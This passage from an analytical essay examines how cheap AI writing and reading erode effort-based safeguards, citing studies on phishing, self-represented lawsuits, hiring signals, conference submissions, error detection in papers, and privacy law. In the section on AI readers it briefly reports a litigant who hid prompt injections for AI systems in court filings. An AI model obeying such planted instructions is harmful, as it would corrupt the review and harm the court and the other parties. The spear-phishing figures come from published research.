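| People who pay | 50 | 30 |
| Income, at $2,000 each | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of conversations, at $20 a reply | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$100,000 | $50,000 |

At these prices, the scammer breaks even when 1% of replies lead to a payment. The plausible email yields more victims, but only 0.5% of its replies lead to a payment, compared with 6% for the absurd one.

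Herley also shows that as susceptible people become rarer, a scammer can profitably attack a far smaller share of them. A scammer who has to be more selective will also turn away some people who would have paid. Everyone else therefore partly protected gullible people, because they might have answered a more convincing email and wasted the scammer's time.

This protection disappears if the conversation costs almost nothing. If an AI model could handle each reply for 20 cents, the plausible email would make $98,000 and the absurd one $59,900, so scammers would no longer have a reason to send the absurd one.

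### Messages written for one person

*Phishing* is sending a message to trick someone into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In *spear phishing*, the sender first learns about the target and tailors the message to them. Spear phishing used to make sense mainly against people with access to a lot of money or secrets.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested how well AI could both research targets and write phishing emails to them. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and divided them into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%, so the checking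 added little. Similar studies a year earlier had found that AI needed human help to match experts.

The system's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The researchers did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. At an assumed $30 an hour, that costs $17 per target, compared with about four cents for the AI system.

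The click rates are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. The participants had also told the researchers their university and field of work, which made them easier to find, and they were expecting marketing emails. After a click, a criminal still has to get money out of the victim and past the bank. But the tailored emails cost four cents each, so even with a far lower click rate they would still be worth sending to people on whom no criminal would have spent half an hour.

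In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that cybercriminals used to target the most common software and make money in ways that worked on every victim, because studying each victim took too long. Language models let them tailor the attack to each person. The team showed that several such attacks were nearly practical in May 2025, though some still cost too much to use widely. If costs have since fallen 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, an attack that cost $5 per victim then would cost less than ten cents now.

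AI can also help recipients detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for anything suspicious in 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that such a filter would be tolerable in daily use, because a filter that wrongly flags 15% of real mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

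Loss figures don't yet show how much tailored fraud has grown. For example, CertiK's total for cryptocurrency losses in the first half of 2026 includes phishing, but doesn't distinguish between tailored and mass-mailed messages.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Honest people also write more when writing gets easier, and someone has to read what they send. Courts have the best records of this, because they count every case and note whether each side has a lawyer.

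*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers filed 4,152 cases in an average quarter before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 6,423 afterwards, an increase of 55%. Cases filed by lawyers fell by 3%. The share filed by people without lawyers had been almost flat for years, then began to grow by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22% in the last quarter of the data.

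This timing suggests that AI is responsible but doesn't prove it. Better evidence comes from *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), which counts cases with a self-represented party on either side. Excluding prisoners' petitions, these rose from 22,234 in fiscal 2022 to 41,377 in fiscal 2025, in courts where a lawsuit used to require pages of legal writing. Claims did not increase in California's small-claims courts, which don't allow lawyers and where a claim is a one-page form. If the cause were people becoming more quarrelsome or less able to afford a lawyer, small claims would probably have risen too.

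Estimates of how many filings AI helped to write are less certain. Cohen-Sasson measured features such as even sentence length and words that AI models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the share of freely written complaints with a strong combination of these features rose by 13.9 percentage points in two large categories of cases. That looks too small to explain a 55% increase, but the measure misses people who used a chatbot for advice and wrote the complaint themselves.

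Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 state-court complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers calibrated their method on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly involved a chatbot. They found that one existing detector could label anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar share for San Francisco. Both figures exclude debt-collection cases.

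Other countries may be seeing the same thing. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) says that Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 such cases in the year to mid-2026, up from 477 the year before, though the court's figures don't show whether AI contributed to the rise.

A moderate increase in letters can cause long delays at an office that was already busy. Suppose a complaints office can answer 100 letters a week and used to get 95. If it now gets 120, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 letters after a year. Anyone who writes then will wait more than ten weeks for an answer, however strong their complaint is.

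### What a cover letter used to show

More staff would clear that backlog, but they wouldn't help an office that used the writing to judge the writer, because when everyone can produce a good letter, the office can no longer tell much from it about who sent it.

Economists call this kind of evidence a *signal*, following work by Michael Spence in 1973. A signal is informative if it costs some people more than others. Suppose a careful application takes a skilled programmer 10 minutes to write, because she sees at once what the job involves, and takes a weak one an hour. If their time is worth $30 an hour and a careful application adds $10 to what each expects to earn, the skilled programmer gains $10 for $5 of her time, so she applies carefully. The weak one would need $30 of time for the same gain, so he doesn't. An employer can then pick out the skilled applicant without knowing anything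 about programming. If AI writes the application for a few cents, both send a careful one and the employer can't tell them apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small jobs. They studied the 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Each application contains a price and a short proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and the website's click records to measure how long applicants spent on it.

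Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more to hire an applicant whose proposal showed they had read the job description. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this measure improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting their price by $26. Applicants who spent more time on a proposal scored higher and were more likely to finish the job successfully, so employers were right to care. The average proposal took only about a minute and a half, so even a little effort made a difference.

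Once AI writing tools were common, employers became much less willing to pay for a tailored proposal. The scores also stopped predicting who would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less effort. Employers also had more than twice as many applications to read, as the number per job rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing the signal affects hiring by modeling the market before ChatGPT and simulating it with proposals that revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had to rely on price and reputation, but able workers tend to charge more, and profile information explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

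These percentages come from a simulation and don't measure what happened to hiring after 2022. Real employers can respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as setting a short test. The total economic loss in the simulation was small, about 1%, because a 5% fall in average wages roughly made up for employers' weaker hires and workers no longer had to spend time on proposals. The main effect was that good workers lost jobs to cheaper ones.

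### STOC 2027

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces both more submissions and a weaker signal. It received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. For the 2027 conference, the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. In November 2026, with the rules in place, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions.

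The program committee has 99 members. If every paper needs three reviews and the committee writes all of them, each member's share rises from about 24 reviews to about 50. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but other conferences need reviewers too. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

Many of the AI-written papers submitted to STOC may be correct and important, unlike the fake bug reports that curl's volunteers received. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and about as good as those at the major conferences, are becoming more common. Solving a hard problem used to be strong evidence that the authors understood it, but STOC's organizers now worry that speakers will be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers,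 which would make the conference much less useful as a place to meet and learn. The organizers also relied on researchers to know how high the standard was and to submit only their best work, but newcomers with an AI model may not know that standard.

STOC now limits each author to five submissions. Authors can't be anonymous, partly because the organizers want them to stand behind their work. All submissions are public, which should discourage unfinished drafts. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but require a listed author to appear and explain the paper. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

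The video is an attempt to create a new signal. Someone who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't would first have to learn it, which would qualify them to give the talk. The video adds little work for reviewers because they don't have to watch it. An author could still read out a script that an AI model wrote, so a few live questions would be a better test, but asking them would take up the reviewers' time again.

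STOC describes the rules as experiments. The cap probably does little to limit the total number of submissions, because most of the growth could come from people who submit one or two papers each.

### People whom the effort kept out

These filters also kept out people with strong claims. Suppose a tenant has an 80% chance of recovering a $600 deposit, so a complaint is worth $480 to her on average. If writing it takes 20 hours and she values her time at $25 an hour, it costs her $500 and she gives up. A company with a 5% chance of winning $100,000 can expect $5,000 on average, so it will pay a lawyer $3,000 to sue. The effort of writing stops the stronger claim and lets the weaker one through because it filters by how much is at stake and how easily people can write, as well as by merit. If AI cuts the tenant's cost to $20, complaining becomes worthwhile for her too.

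Cohen-Sasson's data give this argument some support. The table compares freely written complaints that show strong signs of AI drafting with those that don't, all from after ChatGPT's release.

| | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
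| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among cases with a judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The complaints with signs of AI drafting come more often from first-time plaintiffs, so a few habitual litigants with chatbots can't account for most of them. These complaints look more professional but do somewhat worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may help people draft complaints without helping them obtain a remedy, since a chatbot can supply citations but can't fix a bad case.

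The difference in dismissals is not very large, though. About 39% of the AI-flagged complaints avoided dismissal, against 46% of the others. Part of the gap may exist because the AI-flagged cases are newer on average, since AI drafting became more common each year. The outcomes cover only cases that have ended, and a new case that has already ended is more likely to have been dismissed quickly. The difference in wins is too small to be meaningful, because only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a clear judgment. If people without lawyers keep winning at the same low rate but file 55% more cases, the number of wins will also rise by 55%.

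It is less clear that the new plaintiffs are poor. The share of people without lawyers who got the court fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But there were so many more cases that, based on these shares, the number of waivers still rose by about 30%. Many of the new plaintiffs could pay the fee but perhaps not a lawyer, and some were poor.

Freelancer.com also became more open to newcomers. People who had never won a job there sent 12.5% of the applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards. But this hardly helped them if employers could no longer recognize the good ones. Good programmers with no reviews may have relied the most on proposals that took effort to write.

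Rules against floods of submissions can bring back the old unfairness. ICLR lets established authors submit up to 20 papers each but limits those who have never published at a major conference in the field to one. This makes sense if newcomers send most of the weak papers, but a talented student without well-known colleagues will reach the limit much sooner than a famous professor.

### Letting AI read the mail

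An office that gets twice as many letters can have AI read them. STOC allows its reviewers to use language models, and it made submissions public partly so that reviewers could do this without breaching confidentiality. Feige expects AI to make reviewing faster and better. AI could also help people who have good claims but write badly, if it looks for the facts in a rambling letter that a tired official would have put aside.

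AI readers are in some ways easier to fool than human ones. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) describes a man without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI systems in his court papers and, when he was caught, hid more. Other senders may only want to overload the office that receives their documents. In a podcast from the research organization Forethought, the economist Sam Hammond discusses "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators. The term comes from computing, where attackers send a website so many requests that it can't serve anyone else. An opponent of a new housing development could have an AI model write 5,000 different objections. If a planning office had to answer each one, it would be busy for months, even if AI could read them all in a few hours.

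Reading a request or complaint is often a small part of the work of handling it. An official who gets a request for public records has to search the files and decide what to release. A court can summarize a complaint for a few cents, but if the complaint has merit, a judge still has to hear the case.

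## Does cheap scrutiny favour attackers or defenders?

Fraud, mistakes and neglect have also escaped notice because reading takes effort, and auditors, journal editors and investors can't check everything. The US Government Accountability Office estimates that fraud in federal spending programs costs $233 billion to $521 billion a year and that tax fraud costs another $116 billion to $304 billion, as GovIntegrity (2026) reports in *GAO Just Nearly Doubled the Federal Fraud Bill*. Fraud often leaves contradictions between documents the government already holds, but few officials have time to look for them.

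Optimists add that owners can usually look for flaws before anyone else. A programmer can search code before releasing it, and a legislature can test a bill before passing it. PentesterLab (2026), which trains people to test software security, argues that owners now have better tools too. Companies that sell exploits work in secret and can't send a target's code to a commercial AI service, so they use weaker open-weight models on their own computers. Owners don't need that secrecy and can use the commercial services. They also don't have to prove that a flaw is exploitable before fixing it, and can rewrite any code that looks fragile. Attacks on well-defended software usually need a chain of several flaws, so repairing one of them can stop the whole attack.

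### Mistakes in scientific papers

A reviewer with a few hours for a paper seldom repeats its calculations. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated totals, in 2,500 published papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. A second pass removed likely false alarms. The system found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. Most of the mistakes were minor, but 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, contained one that might change how a reader understood the results.

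The researchers checked 316 of these findings by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. Taken together, these rates suggest that the average paper contains about

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

real mistakes. This is a rough figure, because all the hand-checked papers had at least one finding that looked serious, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

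AI can also find serious errors in research papers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) covers 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with mistakes in proofs or equations that later led to corrections or retractions. A single request to an AI model would have caught more than half of the 29 errors, and Google's more elaborate tool nearly all of them. But every paper in the test was known to contain errors, so the result does not show how often the tools raise false alarms.

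False alarms can be very common. For *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three open-weight models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". One model flagged almost every article, and the number of errors reported depended much more on the model than on the journal. The researchers checked some of the claimed errors and found that a few were plausible but others were trivial or wrong. A checker that flags nearly every paper may therefore be very good or useless, and Bianchi and colleagues could tell which only because people had checked 316 findings.

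*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures both detection and false alarms by testing twelve AI reviewers on 30 recent papers, with 357 planted errors in total, and on clean copies. The team's own reviewer, SKEPTHICAL, retrieves cited papers and runs code to check claims. It was the best at finding citation errors in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where the other models seemed to have better knowledge of the literature.

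AI is also adding errors to papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared 111 million references with databases of real publications. They estimate that papers on four large sites gained about 147,000 references to nonexistent works in 2025. An automatic lookup can find most references that may be invented, yet 78.8% of the invented references got past the moderators of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. When journals published papers from a similar site for biology, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

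Part of the reason may be that someone has to examine the references the lookup can't match. After Zhao and colleagues searched their main databases and cleaned up the results, 1.54% of references still had no match, and many of these were real works that had garbled titles or appeared in obscure places. If such references were spread at random, a journal whose papers cite 40 works each would have to look up at least one reference by hand in about 46% of papers.

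### Audits of public spending

In May 2026 the US health department announced that it was using AI to read at least five years of audits from all 50 states. Organizations that spend $1 million or more of federal money a year must submit these audits. The department found serious weaknesses that had gone uncorrected for five years or longer, and hundreds of organizations that hadn't submitted an audit at all. Its finance chief said the findings had been "hiding in plain sight".

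Somebody had already found and recorded these problems, so AI mainly helped officials notice that nobody had acted on them. Bureaucracy Times' *CMS Found Possible Errors in Medicaid Financial Data* (2026) describes a similar failure at the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Automatic checks flagged possible errors in 57 of the 595 financial reports that states had submitted for 2019, but the agency didn't ask any of the 16 states that had submitted those reports about the errors. Staff had written procedures for missing numbers, which they had used to obtain 192 reports, but none for numbers that looked wrong. Better checks would therefore have flagged more possible errors that the agency didn't ask about.

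Recovering money is harder still. Bureaucracy Times' *HHS Found $658 Million in Potential Pandemic Overpayments* (2026) reports that inspectors found $658 million in possible overpayments to healthcare providers during the pandemic, but the agency responsible says further recovery depends on its resources. In September 2026, HHS OIG's *Recommendations Tracker* listed 1,051 of the inspectors' recommendations as unimplemented. The UK government estimates it lost £10.9 billion of its pandemic spending to fraud and error, and has recovered £1.8 billion, about a sixth.

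Stopping a fraudulent payment is much easier than recovering it. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a British minister credited AI and data-matching with keeping £480 million from fraudsters in a year. Euronews (2025) reports that £186 million of this involved pandemic grants and loans. Governments were matching data long before language models, so AI's share is uncertain. Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority (2026) offers public bodies a tool that searches proposed policies for opportunities for fraud. Pilot users said it cut an assessment from a few days to about half a day. Such a check might catch a gap like the one in the invented heating subsidy before two million households could use it.

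AI can also help when the number of auditors stays the same. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a program to predict corruption in Brazilian municipalities from their budgets. In simulations, using the program's predictions to choose which municipalities to audit caught almost twice as many corrupt ones as choosing at random. The gain might be smaller in practice, since a corrupt mayor who learned which budget lines attract auditors could move the money elsewhere.

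Letting the public search has been less successful so far. On 13 February 2026, a US government team published Medicaid billing records so that anyone could look for fraud, which Health Law Advisor describes as an attempt at crowdsourcing. KFF's *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don’t Tell Us* (2026) explains how the data could mislead searchers. In the government's own example, 10 of the 20 highest-paid "providers" were state or local agencies. The billing code for personal care could cover 15 minutes or a whole day, so an honest carer could look overpaid. In *Before You Cry ‘Fraud’*, the health policy analysts Guyer, Herring and Nolan complained that people were using the data for "reckless speculation". By 27 February the government had taken the records down to improve them, Econ Standard reports.

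### What investors didn't read

Investors have more reason than most auditors to act quickly on what they read, but they missed a lot too. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file detailed annual and quarterly reports, and usually copy most of the wording from the previous one. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) simulated buying shares in companies that had changed little of the wording and betting against those that had changed a lot. The best version of this strategy earned 1.88% a month more than its risks would explain. LeCompte, in *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, puts the gains in the main versions, using data from 1995 to 2014, at 0.18% to 0.55% a month.

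Share prices hardly reacted when the annual reports came out and moved only later, when the same news reached investors in another form. Cohen told Harvard Magazine (2019) that Apple's 2018 annual report had warned about the US trade war with China three or four weeks before the company announced the problem and its shares plummeted. Companies seldom point out what they have changed from the previous year's report, and annual reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*.

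Cohen and colleagues compared reports using simple measures of text similarity, which any investment firm could have run in 1995 without a language model. Few people knew that the comparison was worth making. AI doesn't automatically solve this problem, because somebody still has to ask for the search.

Since then, anyone has been able to copy the strategy. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) finds that patterns of this kind are on average about 50% weaker after researchers publish them. If that holds here, the main versions would now gain about 0.1% to 0.3% a month before trading costs. Sun, a student at the University of California, San Diego, found that from January 2020 to June 2026 a version of the strategy still beat an index fund after adjusting for risk. This is weak evidence, because a strategy can beat an index fund for many reasons.

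Language models can go further and judge what a change means. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), giving models company filings along with a simple prompt raised their portfolios' monthly gain over the market from 0.25% to 1.02%. But the test lasted only ten months, and the study's risk figures imply that monthly results typically varied by about five percentage points, so a gain of 1% a month could easily be luck.

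Markets have one advantage over auditors because investors can act on what they find without anyone first having to write a procedure or win a lawsuit. An investor who spots bad news in a filing sells the shares, which pushes the price toward what it should be.

### The attacker needs only one

Most defenders can't correct a problem just by acting in their own interest. Pessimists point out that an attacker needs one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all of them. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and its owner has a 95% chance of repairing each. The chance of repairing all 20 is

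0.95^20 ≈ 36%

so a thorough attacker gets in 64% of the time. PentesterLab's argument about chains improves these odds. If an attacker has to break through four such layers in turn, and each has its own 20 flaws, the chance of finding all four open is 0.64^4, or about 17%. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is therefore about how many layers a target has. A browser has several, but a small company's website may have only one.

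Venture in Security and PentesterLab also disagree about who has the better AI. Venture in Security expects defenders to spend months deciding where agents may operate and what they may access, while attackers use whatever model works. PentesterLab was describing companies that sell exploits and guard their secrets closely, but a criminal gang may not care whether an AI company sees its target's code, provided the company doesn't block the request. Even a defender with a better model still needs people to check and install fixes, and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software already have more reports than they can handle.

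The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and leaves open how policymakers should shift the balance toward safety.

### More searching on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that which side benefits depends on how much searching both sides do. They compare a defender's position to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is of little use because the attacker goes around it, so doubling its length can make it far more than twice as effective.

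Their model of software starts with a fixed number of flaws, *N*. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, which on average number

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

When attackers and defenders search equally well, more searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 10 flaws. If each side finds one, the defender has probably found a different one, so the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5 on average. Beyond that, the average falls because the defender misses fewer flaws, and it reaches zero when both sides find all 10.

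The model assumes that a defender who finds a flaw also repairs it. If the defender repairs only a share *s* of its finds, the formula becomes

*A* × (*N* − *s* × *D*) / *N*

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws if the defender repairs every find | Usable flaws if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

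In the last column, the defender's position keeps getting worse as both sides search more. With equal searching, the number of usable flaws peaks when each side has found *N*/(2*s*), which is possible only if *s* is more than one half. If the defender repairs half of its finds or fewer, more searching by both sides never starts to help it. The share of finds that defenders eventually repair may therefore matter more than how many they find. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the search with Anthropic's Mythos, repairs fell far behind discoveries.

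*N* isn't fixed, because programmers add flaws as they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would win decisively if they could find most of the flaws in their code faster than new ones appear. They also note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. If both found the same five flaws and the defender repaired them first, the attacker would have none instead of 2.5. The curl project receives duplicate reports from people running the same tools, which suggests that this overlap is considerable.

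*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) replies that the model helps only defenders who invest in searching. Suppose AI lets an attacker find five of the 10 flaws instead of one, while a hospital with no security staff still finds one. The average number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 0.9 to 4.5. Many organizations could stay in the hospital's position for years, even after the best-defended companies become safer.

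The pattern also holds only if attackers have a limited number of ways in. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile attacks on a ship to increasingly favour the attacker as both sides add missiles, because some defensive missiles miss and the defender can't fill the whole sky with them. Phishing looks similar, though they left that case for later work. If a filter stops 97% of phishing emails, a criminal who sends ten times as many will get ten times as many through.

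### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

The answer differs between code, company reports and anonymous posts, but five questions help to sort them. The table applies these questions to self-updating software, such as a popular browser, and to text already published under a pseudonym. A yes helps the owner on every question except the one about exploitation at scale.

| Question | Software that updates itself | Text already published |
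|---|---|---|
| Can the owner look before the attacker? | Yes, before each release | Not before future models do |
| Can what is found be repaired? | Usually, and the repair reaches most users | No, because copies remain |
| Can a find be exploited at scale without further human work? | Yes | Identifying writers, yes; harming them, usually not |
| Are false finds cheap to discard? | Often, by running the exploit | No, since a name is hard to confirm |
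| Does the owner have the money and duty to act? | Usually, if a large company makes it | The writer has little money, and the website little duty |

The browser is at serious risk because an attacker who finds a flaw can automatically exploit it against millions of people. But its maker can search each version for flaws before releasing it, test suspected flaws automatically and send out fixes without asking users to do anything. This gives the maker a good chance of fixing more than half of the flaws it finds. It still has to check each patch, because automatic updates would quickly deliver a bad one to everyone.

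For published text, the question about repair matters most. A scientist who wrote an anonymous review in 2020 can test whether today's models can identify the author, but if one can, the scientist can't take the review back from the people who have it. In the formula, *s* is zero and the result is *A*, so the attacker keeps every find however hard the writer searches. Searching first helps only with unpublished text, and next year's models may easily trace a draft that today's can't.

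## What can replace the cost of attention as a safeguard?

Where owners can't repair what searchers find, lawmakers and institutions may still be able to protect people by other means. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden gives a reason they should at least consider it. He starts from a common definition of a legal right as a duty on other people not to do something to you. If doing it takes enough time and effort, the effect can be the same. For example, finding a stranger's Social Security number in old court papers took a trip to the records office and so much reading that people were about as safe as if a law had forbidden the search.

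Surden calls this kind of safeguard a *latent structural constraint*, latent because nobody put it there on purpose. When courts made their files searchable online, they removed the protection, much as a legislature would by repealing a privacy law, but without a vote.

He wants policymakers to ask three questions before a technology spreads: what it makes easier, what unwanted behavior the old difficulty was preventing, and what else could prevent it. He advises against simply recreating the difficulty, because it also prevented useful things. The trip to the records office put off stalkers, but also tenants who wanted to check on a landlord. A new law can target stalkers more precisely, but it will often be weaker because it mostly threatens punishment afterwards, whereas the old difficulty stopped nearly everyone in advance.

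### Does the old balance deserve to come back?

*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) argues that US courts already adjust the rules for police searches as technology changes. When a new technology makes evidence much easier for the police to get, the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules, and when technology helps criminals hide, the Court tends to loosen them. Kerr compares judges to drivers who keep a constant speed in the mountains by pressing the pedal uphill and easing off downhill. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that he now calls this the Court's "adopted methodology".

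A judge who wants to restore a balance has to choose a moment when it was right. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that judges will choose different moments, that historians know too little about eighteenth-century searches, and that people's concerns have changed since then. Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that any time before the new technology will do, but conceded that his theory doesn't decide hard cases. In *Jones*, the GPS case, the majority tried to preserve the privacy of 1791, while Justice Alito looked back to the time before computers. Kerr presents *Carpenter*, which protected phone location records, as a prominent example of adjustment, yet he thinks the Court decided it wrongly. Tokson concludes in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book, that the method can justify virtually any result.

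A more basic objection is that the old balance was an accident. Bankston and Soltani estimated that following a driver for four weeks cost $184,800, but nobody decided that it should cost that much. David Sklansky, a law professor whose abstract appears in *Fourth Amendment and Participatory Privacy* (2014), rejects the idea that preserving the old amount of privacy can solve these puzzles. In *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, Simmons (2013) adds that cheaper surveillance can benefit everyone, for example when an officer can check from a patrol car whether another car is stolen. He would weigh what a method achieves against the money it takes and the privacy people lose.

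By Bankston and Soltani's figures, a GPS device saves $184,560 over those four weeks. If it catches the same criminals, Simmons's test favors it unless the extra loss of privacy is valued at more than that. But a police force that kept its old budget could track 770 people instead of one. The police would benefit from the lower price, while the 770 people would lose privacy. Simmons acknowledges that this will make police forces too fond of such methods.

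Some of the old balance was deliberate. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* argues that constitutional democracies set up protected areas of private life because states were learning to count and register their citizens. Where the protection was accidental, there is no special reason to restore it in full. However, people relied on it when making other decisions, such as how high to set a fine or how frankly to review a colleague's paper, and those decisions should be reconsidered. Surden's three questions allow for this without assuming that the old level of protection was right.

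Kerr also advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology has settled, since an early ruling may rest on facts that soon change. That is difficult when the price of AI falls 13-fold a year. If a court waited three years to rule on a kind of AI search, the search would become about 2,200 times cheaper in the meantime. The *Chatrie* ruling on phone locations came seven years after the robbery in that case.

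### X-ray glasses

In his essay for FAI, Samuel Hammond imagines everyone owning X-ray glasses and describes three ways a society could respond. Its norms could change so that people no longer minded being seen naked. People could protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the government could ban or regulate the glasses and punish those who misused them.

He doesn't think people would agree not to use the glasses, because each person would be better off breaking the agreement. In an example with two neighbors and invented numbers, each gains 2 points from owning the glasses and loses 5 if the other owns them. If neither buys them, both score 0, and if both buy them, both score −3. Each neighbor scores 2 points more by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy. The same applies to employers who promise not to search applicants' old posts while their competitors do.

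Changed norms may eventually protect people from embarrassment, but not from theft. An employer who finds foolish teenage posts by every applicant has little reason to reject any one of them for theirs. Hammond notes that the United States responded to the September 2001 attacks in all three ways, and he thinks it overreacted. Many of the security procedures remain more than two decades later, so anyone who adds friction in an emergency should also set a date to review it.

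### Limits on use, and deletion

A law can limit who collects information or what they do with it. The legal scholar Bambauer (2024) describes these as rival approaches, one giving people control over their data and the other protecting them from its misuse. Limits on use seem better suited to information that is already public, because it is too late to stop anyone from collecting it.

Limits on how information can be used work best when the use is visible. Kerr has proposed letting police with a warrant search a whole hard drive but barring the use of evidence of unrelated crimes in court. A defense lawyer would notice if prosecutors tried to use it. An employer's reasons for rejecting an applicant are much harder to see. US law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but Hammond argues in the second part of his FAI essay that the ban becomes unenforceable once software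 can do the same job with a secret recording of someone's face.

Restricting information about some people can also hurt others. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The researchers Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. White applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws, and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer ask about criminal records had apparently begun to use race to guess who had one.

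Deleting data is a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's good behavior later. Schneier reports that MIT generally keeps data from its new AI cameras for up to 30 days. New Hampshire requires police to delete a license-plate reading within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle. If cameras read a million plates a day, a 30-day rule leaves 30 million readings to search at any moment, and a three-minute rule leaves about 2,000. Both rules let police catch a stolen car as it passes. Under the shorter rule, police can't reconstruct anyone's movements, including those of a murderer whose victim is found a week later.

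Keeping less data worked as a safeguard for Google, which can no longer answer geofence warrants because location histories are now on users' own phones. But keeping less data can also mean losing its social benefits. A hospital that deletes its records early may never discover that a drug harms patients ten years after they take it. Ben-Shahar's *Data's Benefits* argues that legal writing on data hardly mentions such benefits.

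### Fees, deposits and caps

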